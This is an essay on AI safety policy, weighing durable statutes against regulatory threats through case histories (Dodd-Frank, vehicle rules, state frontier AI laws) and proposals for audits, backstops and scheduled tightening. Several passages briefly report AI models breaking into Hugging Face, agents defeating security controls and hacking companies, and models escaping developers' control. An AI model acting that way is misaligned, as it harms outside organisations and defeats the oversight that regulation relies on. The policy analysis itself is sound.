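The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion if it saw a need. Seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for the change. The change came in the law's eighth year, within Ragusa's ten-year window, and left most of the act in place.

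The Federal Reserve then chose lighter rules for many of the banks in between. One was Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have had about 9 percent fewer easily sold assets than required in December 2022, and about 17 percent fewer in February 2023. It would have had to fix the shortfall or answer to its supervisors.

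The looser rules probably made the failure more likely, but stricter ones might not have prevented it. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. Supervisors had also found serious weaknesses at the bank and had been slow to make it correct them. According to the review, both the looser rules and a change in the culture of supervision were to blame. A company that followed only the text of Dodd-Frank would have seen a modest amendment, but the bank's actual obligations had fallen considerably more.

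### The vehicle rules of 2025 and 2026

The federal government undid vehicle rules in three ways in under a year. Congress cancelled EPA permissions for California to set stricter standards than the federal ones. Daily Caller News Foundation lists the phase-out of petrol-car sales among the policies that Republicans overturned through these cancellations.

It was unclear whether Congress could use the Congressional Review Act for this. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that the permissions were not rules, and in April 2025 the Senate's parliamentarian advised that they did not qualify for a fast vote. The Senate's Republican majority changed the practice on 21 May, when, according to LegiPlex, the Senate sustained a ruling that widened the use of fast-track votes. Procedural protections can therefore weaken just when a regulated industry's allies most want them to, and a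 firm that uses past practice to estimate how long a rule will last may be too confident.

In July 2025 Congress set the maximum fine for missing federal fuel economy standards at $0 but left the standards in law. The road safety agency told carmakers that it would not collect fines for model years from 2022 onward, so companies that had spent money to comply got no advantage over those that had not.

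In February 2026 the EPA repealed its own greenhouse gas standards for vehicles by withdrawing its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. It had proposed the change only the previous summer.

Congress did not repeal the Clean Air Act, and carmakers still had to meet limits on the pollutants that the 1970 amendments addressed. Those limits had lasted for decades, and catalytic converters were by then ordinary equipment that suppliers had reason to keep selling. The newer rules depended more on an agency's reading of an old statute, and many carmakers had not finished making the investments the rules required. This suggests that a standard is less likely to be undone once firms have paid to meet it, although the older limits also had more public support.

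The same history is a reason to consider a statute separately from the rules made under it. If Congress told an agency to set security standards for AI developers, that duty might last for 50 years while the standards changed with each president.

### Executive Order 14110

The main federal duties on frontier developers lasted even less time. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require these reports regularly. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

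The order lasted less than 15 months, but some of its effects outlived it. California and New York adopted its computing threshold in their statutes. The government also kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had created to test models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Developers no longer had to report their test results to the federal government, but it still employed some of the people who could examine them.

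Federal testing of AI models under a June 2026 order is voluntary. A president can revoke the order, and a developer can refuse to take part. Officials had a similar problem before 2008, when investment banks could leave the SEC's supervision programme. Voluntary testing may still find dangers that a developer missed, but it gives a developer that is behind its rivals little reason to accept a delay.

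### Attempts to displace state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The rest of the bill became law three days later, reducing fines for missing fuel economy standards to $0 and cutting clean energy credits. Congress was willing to weaken federal rules but not to suspend state AI laws, perhaps because many Republican states had passed their own.

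Trump next tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a request with no legal force of its own. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrode conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

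Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down, for instance because it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but it has to win the case.

Colorado shows that a lawsuit can matter even without a ruling. The legislature had delayed the state's 2024 act, which included a duty of care, to June 2026 before Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had decided the case, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

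The suits were probably not the only reason for the retreat, since Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original act and businesses had lobbied against it for two years. Colorado's duty of care was on the statute book for two years without taking effect. A developer that had prepared early would have wasted some of its money, while one that had ignored the duty would have lost nothing. A long delay before a law takes effect gives firms time to comply, but it also gives opponents time to change the law before anyone benefits from it.

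Congress returned to the subject in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that none of the previous year's main attempts to override state laws was a statute.

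### Which AI duties are in force

In early December 2026, California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier AI laws that developers already had to follow. The first duties under the New York and Illinois laws were due to begin in January 2027. No federal measure had displaced any of the three.

The European Union's duties on the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying a different part of the AI Act, on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, by up to 16 months. It did not propose moving the start date for the duties on general-purpose models. But the proposal came less than a year before the high-risk duties were due to begin, so a company could reasonably wonder whether later deadlines would hold.

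A duty that is in force may still go unenforced. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it doesn't show how the state will enforce SB 53. Those older laws may be harder to remove. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place laws that apply to businesses generally, and an AI company that wanted to abolish them would have to persuade legislators to give up laws that are also used against many other industries.

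Courts can also narrow a duty without striking it down. Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2022) stress in *Stepping on Congress* that a law's effect often depends on how judges interpret it and reconcile it with other laws. SB 53 is vulnerable to this because many of its reporting duties depend on phrases such as "materially increases" catastrophic risk, which courts have had little chance to define.

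### How much longer a statute lasts

An average executive order is much less important than a major law, so the studies of orders and statutes do not yield a single ratio. Close referendums give a better comparison. Since 1900, American voters have decided hundreds of state policies by margins of less than 2.5 percentage points. The policies that narrowly pass should be much like those that narrowly fail, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote.

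A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. The gap was already more than 40 percentage points after 20 years. Smaller samples of legislation show a similar pattern, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

Enacting a measure roughly doubled the chance that it would be in force in the long run. Most of the defeated policies were still not in force after 100 years, and companies facing them had no legal duty in the meantime. A defeated measure can come back, though, which is some reassurance to people who would leave a threat unresolved. The figures do not measure how strictly the policies were enforced or how much effort companies made.

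The advantage may be smaller for AI. Policies seem to last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote, and policies that later attracted more interest were less persistent. Interest in AI is growing quickly, so legislators are likely to revisit these laws, whether to strengthen or weaken them. SB 53 is also in its first year, when a law has few defenders with money at stake. A statute that sets its own penalties and lets several officials enforce it should be harder to weaken than one that depends on a single agency.

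Unlike a threat that has passed, a neglected statute may still be enforced later. If an attorney general ignores SB 53, a successor may be able to pursue a recent breach, provided the time limit for bringing a case has not run out and the legislature has not forgiven the breach. A developer that skips a promised eight-week test therefore has to consider the next attorney general as well as the present one. No later official can punish a developer for ignoring a bill that died.

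## Does a modest law lead to a stronger one or block it?

A frontier AI law that stays in force for decades does less good if it prevents a better one from passing. Some safety advocates fear that a weak law will use up the political pressure for a strong one. Others expect a weak law to make a stronger one more likely, because officials gain experience, evidence accumulates and new groups gain a stake in stricter rules.

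The more a modest law achieves, the more it can reduce the chance of a stronger law before it does net harm. Suppose a strong law would produce ten units of safety effort and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so waiting for it is worth five units on average. A modest law would produce four units unless the strong one replaces it. Leaving voluntary effort aside, the modest law is worse than waiting only if it cuts the strong law's chance to below about 17 percent. If the modest law produces just one unit, because it mostly repeats what companies already do, it is worse than waiting if that chance falls below about 44 percent.

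### How a modest law can block a stronger one

Legislators have limited time, and those who have just voted for an AI law can tell voters that the legislature has dealt with the problem. Taking up the subject again means another fight with the industry. The public may also assume that someone is now overseeing AI companies.

Companies may come to defend a law they once opposed, because a developer that built its compliance system around one set of definitions would have to pay to adapt to another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national compliance standard. A developer could tell a fourth state that stricter rules would disrupt that standard.

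A modest law in one state can also weaken a bill in another. New York's senate passed a bill with a ban on dangerous models more than three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. New York's governor then based a rewrite of the bill on SB 53 and left the ban out. The ban might have failed without SB 53, since the governor could have vetoed the bill, but SB 53 gave the ban's opponents a ready-made alternative.

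### Do voluntary programmes satisfy the public?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies' own efforts reduce demand for a law. In experiments, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and recorded how each group responded. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later study, notes that the experiments covered six environmental issues and that few other scholars had asked whether private rules change what voters want from government.

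Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues made the stronger claim that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies joined.

These results support the assumption in economic models of forestalling that voluntary effort can weaken a regulatory threat. They also suggest that firms may not have to offer much. If a modest programme reduces support for a strong law among activists and officials as well as voters, the public may give up that law for little in return.

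A prominent company that refuses to join voluntary safety efforts may sustain demand for a law, so free-riding could partly protect the public. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. A Google DeepMind employee who had already called for government help in slowing the AI race said the pause had not changed their mind, and doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

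A modest statute binds every company it covers, including those that would refuse to sign a voluntary pledge. If people respond to a statute as they do to a voluntary programme, passing one could therefore reduce demand for stricter rules more than a pledge with holdouts would. Malhotra and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether it would persist after a serious accident.

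Activists do not have to stop campaigning when a company makes a concession. In Egorov and Harstad's model (*Private Politics and Public Regulation*), activists may continue to boycott a company that hopes to avoid regulation, since doing so makes regulation more likely.

### Federal floors and ceilings

A change in public opinion can overcome these political obstacles, but federal preemption can stop a state from acting even when its voters and legislators want to. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states require more, while a *ceiling* prevents them from doing so. The Clean Air Act is generally a floor for factories but a ceiling for new cars, where California has an exception. States can also impose ceilings on local governments, as SB 53 does by displacing local rules on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

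In the earlier example, suppose only a state could pass the strong law. A federal law that produced four units and barred states from requiring more would rule out the strong law. The public would get four units instead of the five it could expect from waiting.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was a weak federal law that lasted a long time. It let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new testing. To restrict one, the EPA had to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. After a court threw out most of its asbestos ban in 1991, the agency largely stopped trying to restrict existing chemicals under the act. Congress did not fix these provisions until 2016.

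The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 mostly left states free to regulate a chemical until the EPA had done so. The EPA seldom did, so states passed their own restrictions, for example on flame retardants and on bisphenol A in baby bottles. Manufacturers that sold nationwide then had a reason to accept a stronger federal law if it also made rules more uniform.

The 2016 amendments were a compromise. They require the EPA to review chemicals already in use and judge their risks without considering cost, and the agency no longer has to prove that its chosen measure is the least burdensome. But states generally cannot adopt new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating it. After the EPA's final decision, states cannot restrict the uses it examined because of the same risks, even if it decided that no restriction was needed. Older state restrictions remain in force,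 and states can apply for waivers.

The weak law therefore led to a stronger one, but only after 40 years, and partly because states had been free to act in the meantime. A federal AI law that copied SB 53 and barred states from requiring more would remove that pressure from the states. If Congress had passed such a law in 2025, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement in 2026.

A single bill can raise the minimum standard and also stop states from exceeding it. The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have made large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The verifier would have judged whether a developer's safety framework was adequate as well as whether the developer complied with the law, which is more than Illinois requires.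 The draft would also have displaced state laws for three years. That is much shorter than 40 years, but states can add requirements faster than that, as Illinois did when it added audits just over nine months after California enacted a law without them.

### How the Clean Air Act grew

American air pollution law began with statutes far weaker than the 1970 amendments. In 1955 Congress did little more than pay for research. In 1965 it authorised federal limits on car exhaust. The first limits, for 1968 models, followed those California had applied two years earlier. In 1967 Congress barred states other than California from setting their own limits for new cars, but let California set stricter ones. In the 1970 amendments it ordered a 90 percent cut in car emissions. It weakened the limit on nitrogen oxides in 1977, then restored the original 0.4 grams per mile in 1990.

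California's early rules gave Congress evidence that carmakers could meet a limit in a very large market. Regulators also developed driving tests and hired engineers who could challenge the industry's claims, and catalyst makers gained an interest in strict standards. Letting one state go first meant carmakers faced two sets of rules instead of 50. Other states have been able to adopt California's limits since 1977, but this arrangement is not secure, as Congress showed when it cancelled California's permissions in 2025.

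The 1970 amendments had other causes besides the earlier laws. Millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April, and President Nixon was competing on the environment with Senator Muskie, a likely opponent in the next election. Public alarm might have produced a strict law even if Congress had never passed the weaker ones.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois offers the best evidence that a modest AI law can lead to a stronger one. Its legislators copied most of California's SB 53 and added the annual audit that that state had dropped. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the House approved the bill on 27 May 2026. MeriTalk gives the votes as 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. The legislature therefore acted before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

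SB 53 probably made this easier. Developers were already complying with similar requirements in California, so the audit was the main new demand to negotiate. But concern about AI was also growing. In June, Amodei wrote that risks that once seemed abstract were now "clearly here".

California's legislators had repeatedly tried to require audits. The Assembly committee lists several bills that lost their audit requirements, including SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots. Trade groups opposing one bill, AB 1405, argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no common standards or way to hold auditors accountable. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for setting standards and holding auditors accountable, not a lack of interest in audits.

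In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. A developer that volunteers for one under SB 813 can use it as evidence if it is sued over harm caused by its AI, but the audit does not settle the case.

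A later law could require audits more quickly because California will already have qualified auditors. But developers could also use voluntary audits to argue that a requirement is unnecessary. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that officials might find this persuasive if every large developer took part in the audits.

SB 53 did not start this work. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* lists that bill as introduced in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law.

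### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had lobbied against the bill in 2025 and supported it only after Newsom signed it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

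The July break-in, which SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report, is the most obvious reason for the change. The company may also have wanted its rivals to bear costs it was already paying. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary.

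OpenAI says it supports "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. This gives the company a reason to help improve state laws. But when Congress adopts that standard, it could also bar states from passing stricter rules.

### The governor's order and its results

Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It told state agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws and to recommend changes to existing AI safety law by 16 November. They had to consider at least four:

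- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover losses of control like those that developers had recently disclosed

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which the governor's office published on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

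These proposals go well beyond SB 53, and the shutdown power goes further than SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside advisers, had earlier proposed licensing private regulators. Newsom also asked Congress to adopt the framework or use it as a minimum standard, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

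None of this was law by early December. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, had called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly. A special session would let new laws take effect sooner, but Becerra would probably be the one to decide whether to call it.

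### The law or the summer's incidents?

| Change in 2026 | Likely contribution of SB 53 | Likely contribution of the July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois requires annual audits | Supplied most of the text | None, since the legislature had already voted |
| California passes SB 813 and AB 1405 | Small, since SB 813 came first | May have helped final passage |
| OpenAI asks for a stronger law | Provided a law to amend | Main trigger |
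| Newsom orders a review and publishes recommendations | Provided reports to verify and definitions to widen | Main trigger |

It is hard to credit SB 53 with Newsom's change of mind about shutdown powers. He vetoed a bill containing a shutdown requirement in 2024, and SB 53 did not revive that requirement. The September order cites AI agents that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies, and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, also attributes the reversal to growing public alarm and notes that Newsom is a likely presidential candidate in 2028.

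*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws, but the most influential evidence in 2026 came from incidents that the law did not require companies to disclose. SB 53 helped in a more practical way, by creating duties that legislators could then strengthen. Developers already had to file documents, so officials could ask how to verify them. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, also advised on the recommendations.

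The events of 2026 do not support the strongest version of the blocking argument, that a modest law ends demand for further regulation. California was considering much stricter rules less than a year after SB 53 took effect. But without the incidents, the state's legislators might have been content with voluntary audits.

Researchers could separate the two causes better by comparing states that faced the same news. If states with a frontier AI law tightened their rules sooner than states where a similar bill narrowly failed, that would suggest the first law helped. States without a law might instead pass stricter ones because they have no modest law to settle for. The comparison would work only if Congress left both groups free to pass such laws.

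## Which posture AI safety advocates should pursue

The incidents of 2026 gave safety advocates more political support than they had when California passed SB 53, but the advocates disagree about what to ask for. Some want binding safety standards, some want to slow AI development, and others would limit the law to disclosure until there is better evidence. Critics say the companies now asking for rules mainly want to hold back smaller rivals.

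### What each camp recommends

Encode, a youth-led group that helped pass California's AI laws, wants the state to enforce minimum safety standards that a model must meet before release, according to Moses. In September 2026, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and 18 other organisations asked Senate leaders for federal standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary openness goes, and that developers had not been fully open about models escaping their control.

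Supporters of a slowdown doubt that safety standards would achieve enough. In a reply to Moses, the commenter Raemon argues that the next few models won't be unsafe, so the priority should be to slow down training. On this view, safety requirements would do little more than briefly delay development. The two camps overlap, since the Future of Life Institute also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

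It is unclear what a ban on recursive self-improvement, one form a slowdown could take, would cover. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would apply to a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or to one whose agent runs experiments and picks the best results. Legislators could instead limit computing power, which is easier to measure but becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as training methods improve.

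Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because the law collects information without fixing technical requirements, so legislators can write rules for risks that developers have actually found. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, credited SB 53's drafters with restraint. Ziosi calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench bad rules and acting late can leave the public exposed.

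Reason worries that developers might treat SB 53's quarterly risk summaries as a formality, and that the law's computing threshold will become outdated. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, as Reason says it often has, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power in four years. Reason also warns that legislators may impose stricter rules if the reports prove useless. Companies that prefer light rules therefore have a reason to make their disclosures informative.

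VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, rejects the companies' proposals as "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs but the makers of many small custom models cannot. A $5 million audit, for example, would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05 percent of its revenue and a company with $20 million in sales 25 percent.

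This objection is weak against the state laws, which put their heavier duties only on companies with revenues above $500 million, but stronger against Anthropic's leaked draft. Sacks said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its lower computing threshold would eventually cover startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue threshold might therefore win over some opponents, but it would also exempt small companies that build dangerous models.

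Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. He told the leading companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But without an exemption, an agreement to slow down together could be illegal. Europe's strict liability rules for software, which start on 9 December 2026, supplement the AI Act's duties, so Europe is not a model for relying on liability alone either.

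### The argument over 2023

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause reopened an old dispute about strategy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks safety advocates chose badly about three years earlier. They could have told policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and asked for direct limits. Most instead worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on company policies that promised safeguards, or a pause, if a model failed the tests. Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the field's talent and money moved into such plans.

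He argues that nobody has yet worked out how to write such a conditional trigger into law, whereas politicians have proposed direct measures, including the liability provisions in SB 1047 and a moratorium on new data centres. He would have supported a short pause in 2023, mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely, though he does not claim that one was achievable then.

Karnofsky agrees that political support for slowing AI fell well short of what he had hoped, but he thinks this counts even more heavily against campaigning for an immediate pause. In his view, testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards to match has changed how companies behave and has shaped both SB 53 and the European code, while explicit attempts to slow AI have made no progress. He also objects that Habryka compares direct regulation, a broad category, with one specific kind of company policy.

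A commenter on *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* made an earlier, more cautious version of Karnofsky's case. The commenter did not know whether governments would ever agree to a conditional pause, but thought it would be much more feasible once good safety standards existed and there was strong evidence of danger.

The voluntary policies may also have displaced stricter laws. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says people used the policies to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that the aim had been to get such commitments into law. He added that precise thresholds had proved very hard to set years in advance, and that trying them voluntarily had at least kept a bad rule from becoming law.

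The laws passed so far support Karnofsky's position, since all three states require frameworks and none limits training. But legislators tend to pass what advocates and companies have prepared, so this record cannot show what a larger campaign for direct limits would have won. The newest federal proposals make the two approaches look more compatible. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would let federal officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Officials could not enforce this direct limit without the kind of testing that Karnofsky's side spent three years developing.

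### How long the effort has to last

An advocate choosing between a strong threat and a weak law needs to estimate when the most dangerous models will arrive. Suppose a threat yields 9 units of safety effort a year and has a 70 percent chance of surviving from one year to the next, while a weak law yields 4 units and has a 95 percent chance. Both last through the first year. In the second, the threat yields an average of 6.3 units (9 × 0.7) and the law 3.8 (4 × 0.95).

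| Years counted | Total from the threat | Total from the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| 9 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 51.3 |

A pending regulatory threat produces more total safety effort than enacted minimum rules over the first eight years, but the rules overtake it in the ninth. Advocates who expect the decisive period to end within three years should therefore prefer the threat, while those planning for 20 years should prefer the rules. However, this result is sensitive to the inputs.

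| Change to the example | Year in which the law overtakes |
|---|---|
| Threat has a 50% chance of surviving each year | 5th |
| Threat has an 85% chance | 27th |
| Threat yields only 5 units | 3rd |
| Law yields 6 units | 5th |
| Law yields only 1 unit | Never |
| Law's duties start two years after it passes | 13th |

If most of the danger comes from one future model, its developer's safety effort in the year of release matters more than the total over time. By the fourth year, the law yields 3.4 units of effort on average and the threat yields 3.1. An advocate who expects the critical release in year five should therefore choose the law, even though the threat has still produced much more effort in total.

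The example assumes that a threat produces nothing after it ends, which is sometimes too pessimistic. The strict bill might pass, or companies might keep up their effort afterwards, as most banks kept their lower overdraft fees. But nine units a year is generous for a bill that the president is likely to veto.

The choice also becomes easier if some of the threat remains after the weak law passes. Suppose developers still make extra effort to avoid a stricter law, and this extra effort fades at the threat's old rate of 30 percent a year. If it starts at 5 units, the law and the remaining threat together produce as much effort as the original threat in the first year and more in every later year. If it starts at 2.5 units, the combination matches the original threat in total effort over five years. Matching it over three years requires a start of about 3.8 units. Advocates with short timelines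 therefore have the most reason to ask whether a modest law would end the pressure for a stricter one.

### Laws that keep the pressure on

Legislators can also write some of the threat into the law itself.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator begins with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if a firm does not cooperate, and at the top can take away its licence. It moves back down when the firm improves. Most cases should end near the bottom, because firms know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

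An AI law could let a regulator respond in steps if it doubted a developer's plan for testing biological weapons risk. The regulator could first ask for a better plan, then publish its objections, impose a fine linked to revenue, delay the model's release, and finally suspend the developer's right to train models above a certain size. The harshest penalty under SB 53 is a modest fine.

The pyramid assumes that the regulator can see whether a firm is cooperating and will have time to respond. For risks where the first serious breach could be a catastrophe, the regulator has to start near the top. Officials who work closely with a few companies may also grow reluctant to escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to prosecute if the regulator failed to act, which would partly protect against this kind of capture.

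A backstop is a strict rule that takes effect automatically if a condition is not met. In 1984 Congress, impatient with the EPA's slow progress on hazardous waste, set deadlines for the agency to decide how companies must treat each group of wastes before disposing of them on land. If the agency missed the early deadlines, limited restrictions would take effect. If it still had no standard for a waste by 8 May 1990, companies could not dispose of that waste on land at all.

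These provisions, known as "hammers", changed who gained from delay, because companies facing a ban now needed the EPA to finish its rules. The agency completed the last group of rules that May. But haste can produce weak rules, and in 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected some of the standards because they let companies dilute certain wastes without treating them adequately.

An AI law could give a regulator 12 months to write a standard for testing models for biological weapons risks. If the regulator missed the deadline, a default rule would require every large developer to complete eight weeks of outside testing before each release. Officials might write a feeble standard to meet the deadline, so the law should also state what the standard has to achieve. The default rule also has to be tolerable, because Congress would probably postpone one that banned all new models.

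Legislators could also create a backstop for individual companies. For example, a law could require an audit of any developer that had not published one by a certain date. Developers would then know what would happen if they did nothing, instead of having to guess whether a bill would pass. Because the condition would apply to each company separately, none could free-ride on the others' efforts.

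Under **scheduled tightening**, the law sets stricter requirements for future dates, so nobody has to win another vote. It might require large developers to reach the third of RAND's five security levels by 2028 and the fourth by 2030. Suppliers could invest with some confidence, and developers would gain from moving early. The schedule could be too slow if AI advances faster than legislators expected, and companies could lobby to postpone each step, as carmakers did in the 1970s. Giving an official the power to bring dates forward would help with a slow schedule, but probably not with the lobbying.

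A sunset date ends a law unless legislators renew it. It forces them to review rules that may be outdated, and it can win votes from people who fear permanent regulation. But it lets opponents end the law by blocking renewal. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A developer might also put off costly safeguards if it expects the requirement for them to expire.

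Advocates should therefore choose carefully which provisions expire. If Congress insists on displacing state AI laws, the displacement could end after three years while the federal safety duties continue. Companies that valued uniform rules would then have to offer Congress something for an extension. If the duties expired and the displacement did not, the companies could wait for the duties to end.

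### Matching the posture to the politics

| Condition | Posture it favours |
|---|---|
| A strict bill could pass soon, and outsiders can see what companies do | Keep the threat open for a limited time |
| The strict bill has little chance, or companies can undo their effort unseen | Enact a minimum now |
| Inspectors can measure the result, and engineers have plausible ways to achieve it | Set a standard beyond current practice, with a deadline |
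| Risks change quickly, and a regulator has expert staff and real sanctions | Impose a general duty |
| A modest bill would stop states from going further | Oppose it, or put an expiry date on that part |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill needs two-thirds of each house to become law without the president's signature. Sacks has said fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium in September and put responsibility for safety on the companies (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

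Republicans are not united, however. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. In September, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

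A bill that survives this process will probably be modest. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto for that reason and hopes for a light-touch law. Advocates could still do well to accept a modest bill if it leaves the states free to act and the strict bills are unlikely to become law.

*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should act decisively and that the states should not take the lead, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. This is a good argument for federal powers over the most dangerous models. But Trump cannot veto a California law, so as long as he opposes strict rules, the states may be more likely than Congress to pass a strong law, and their threat to do so may be more credible.

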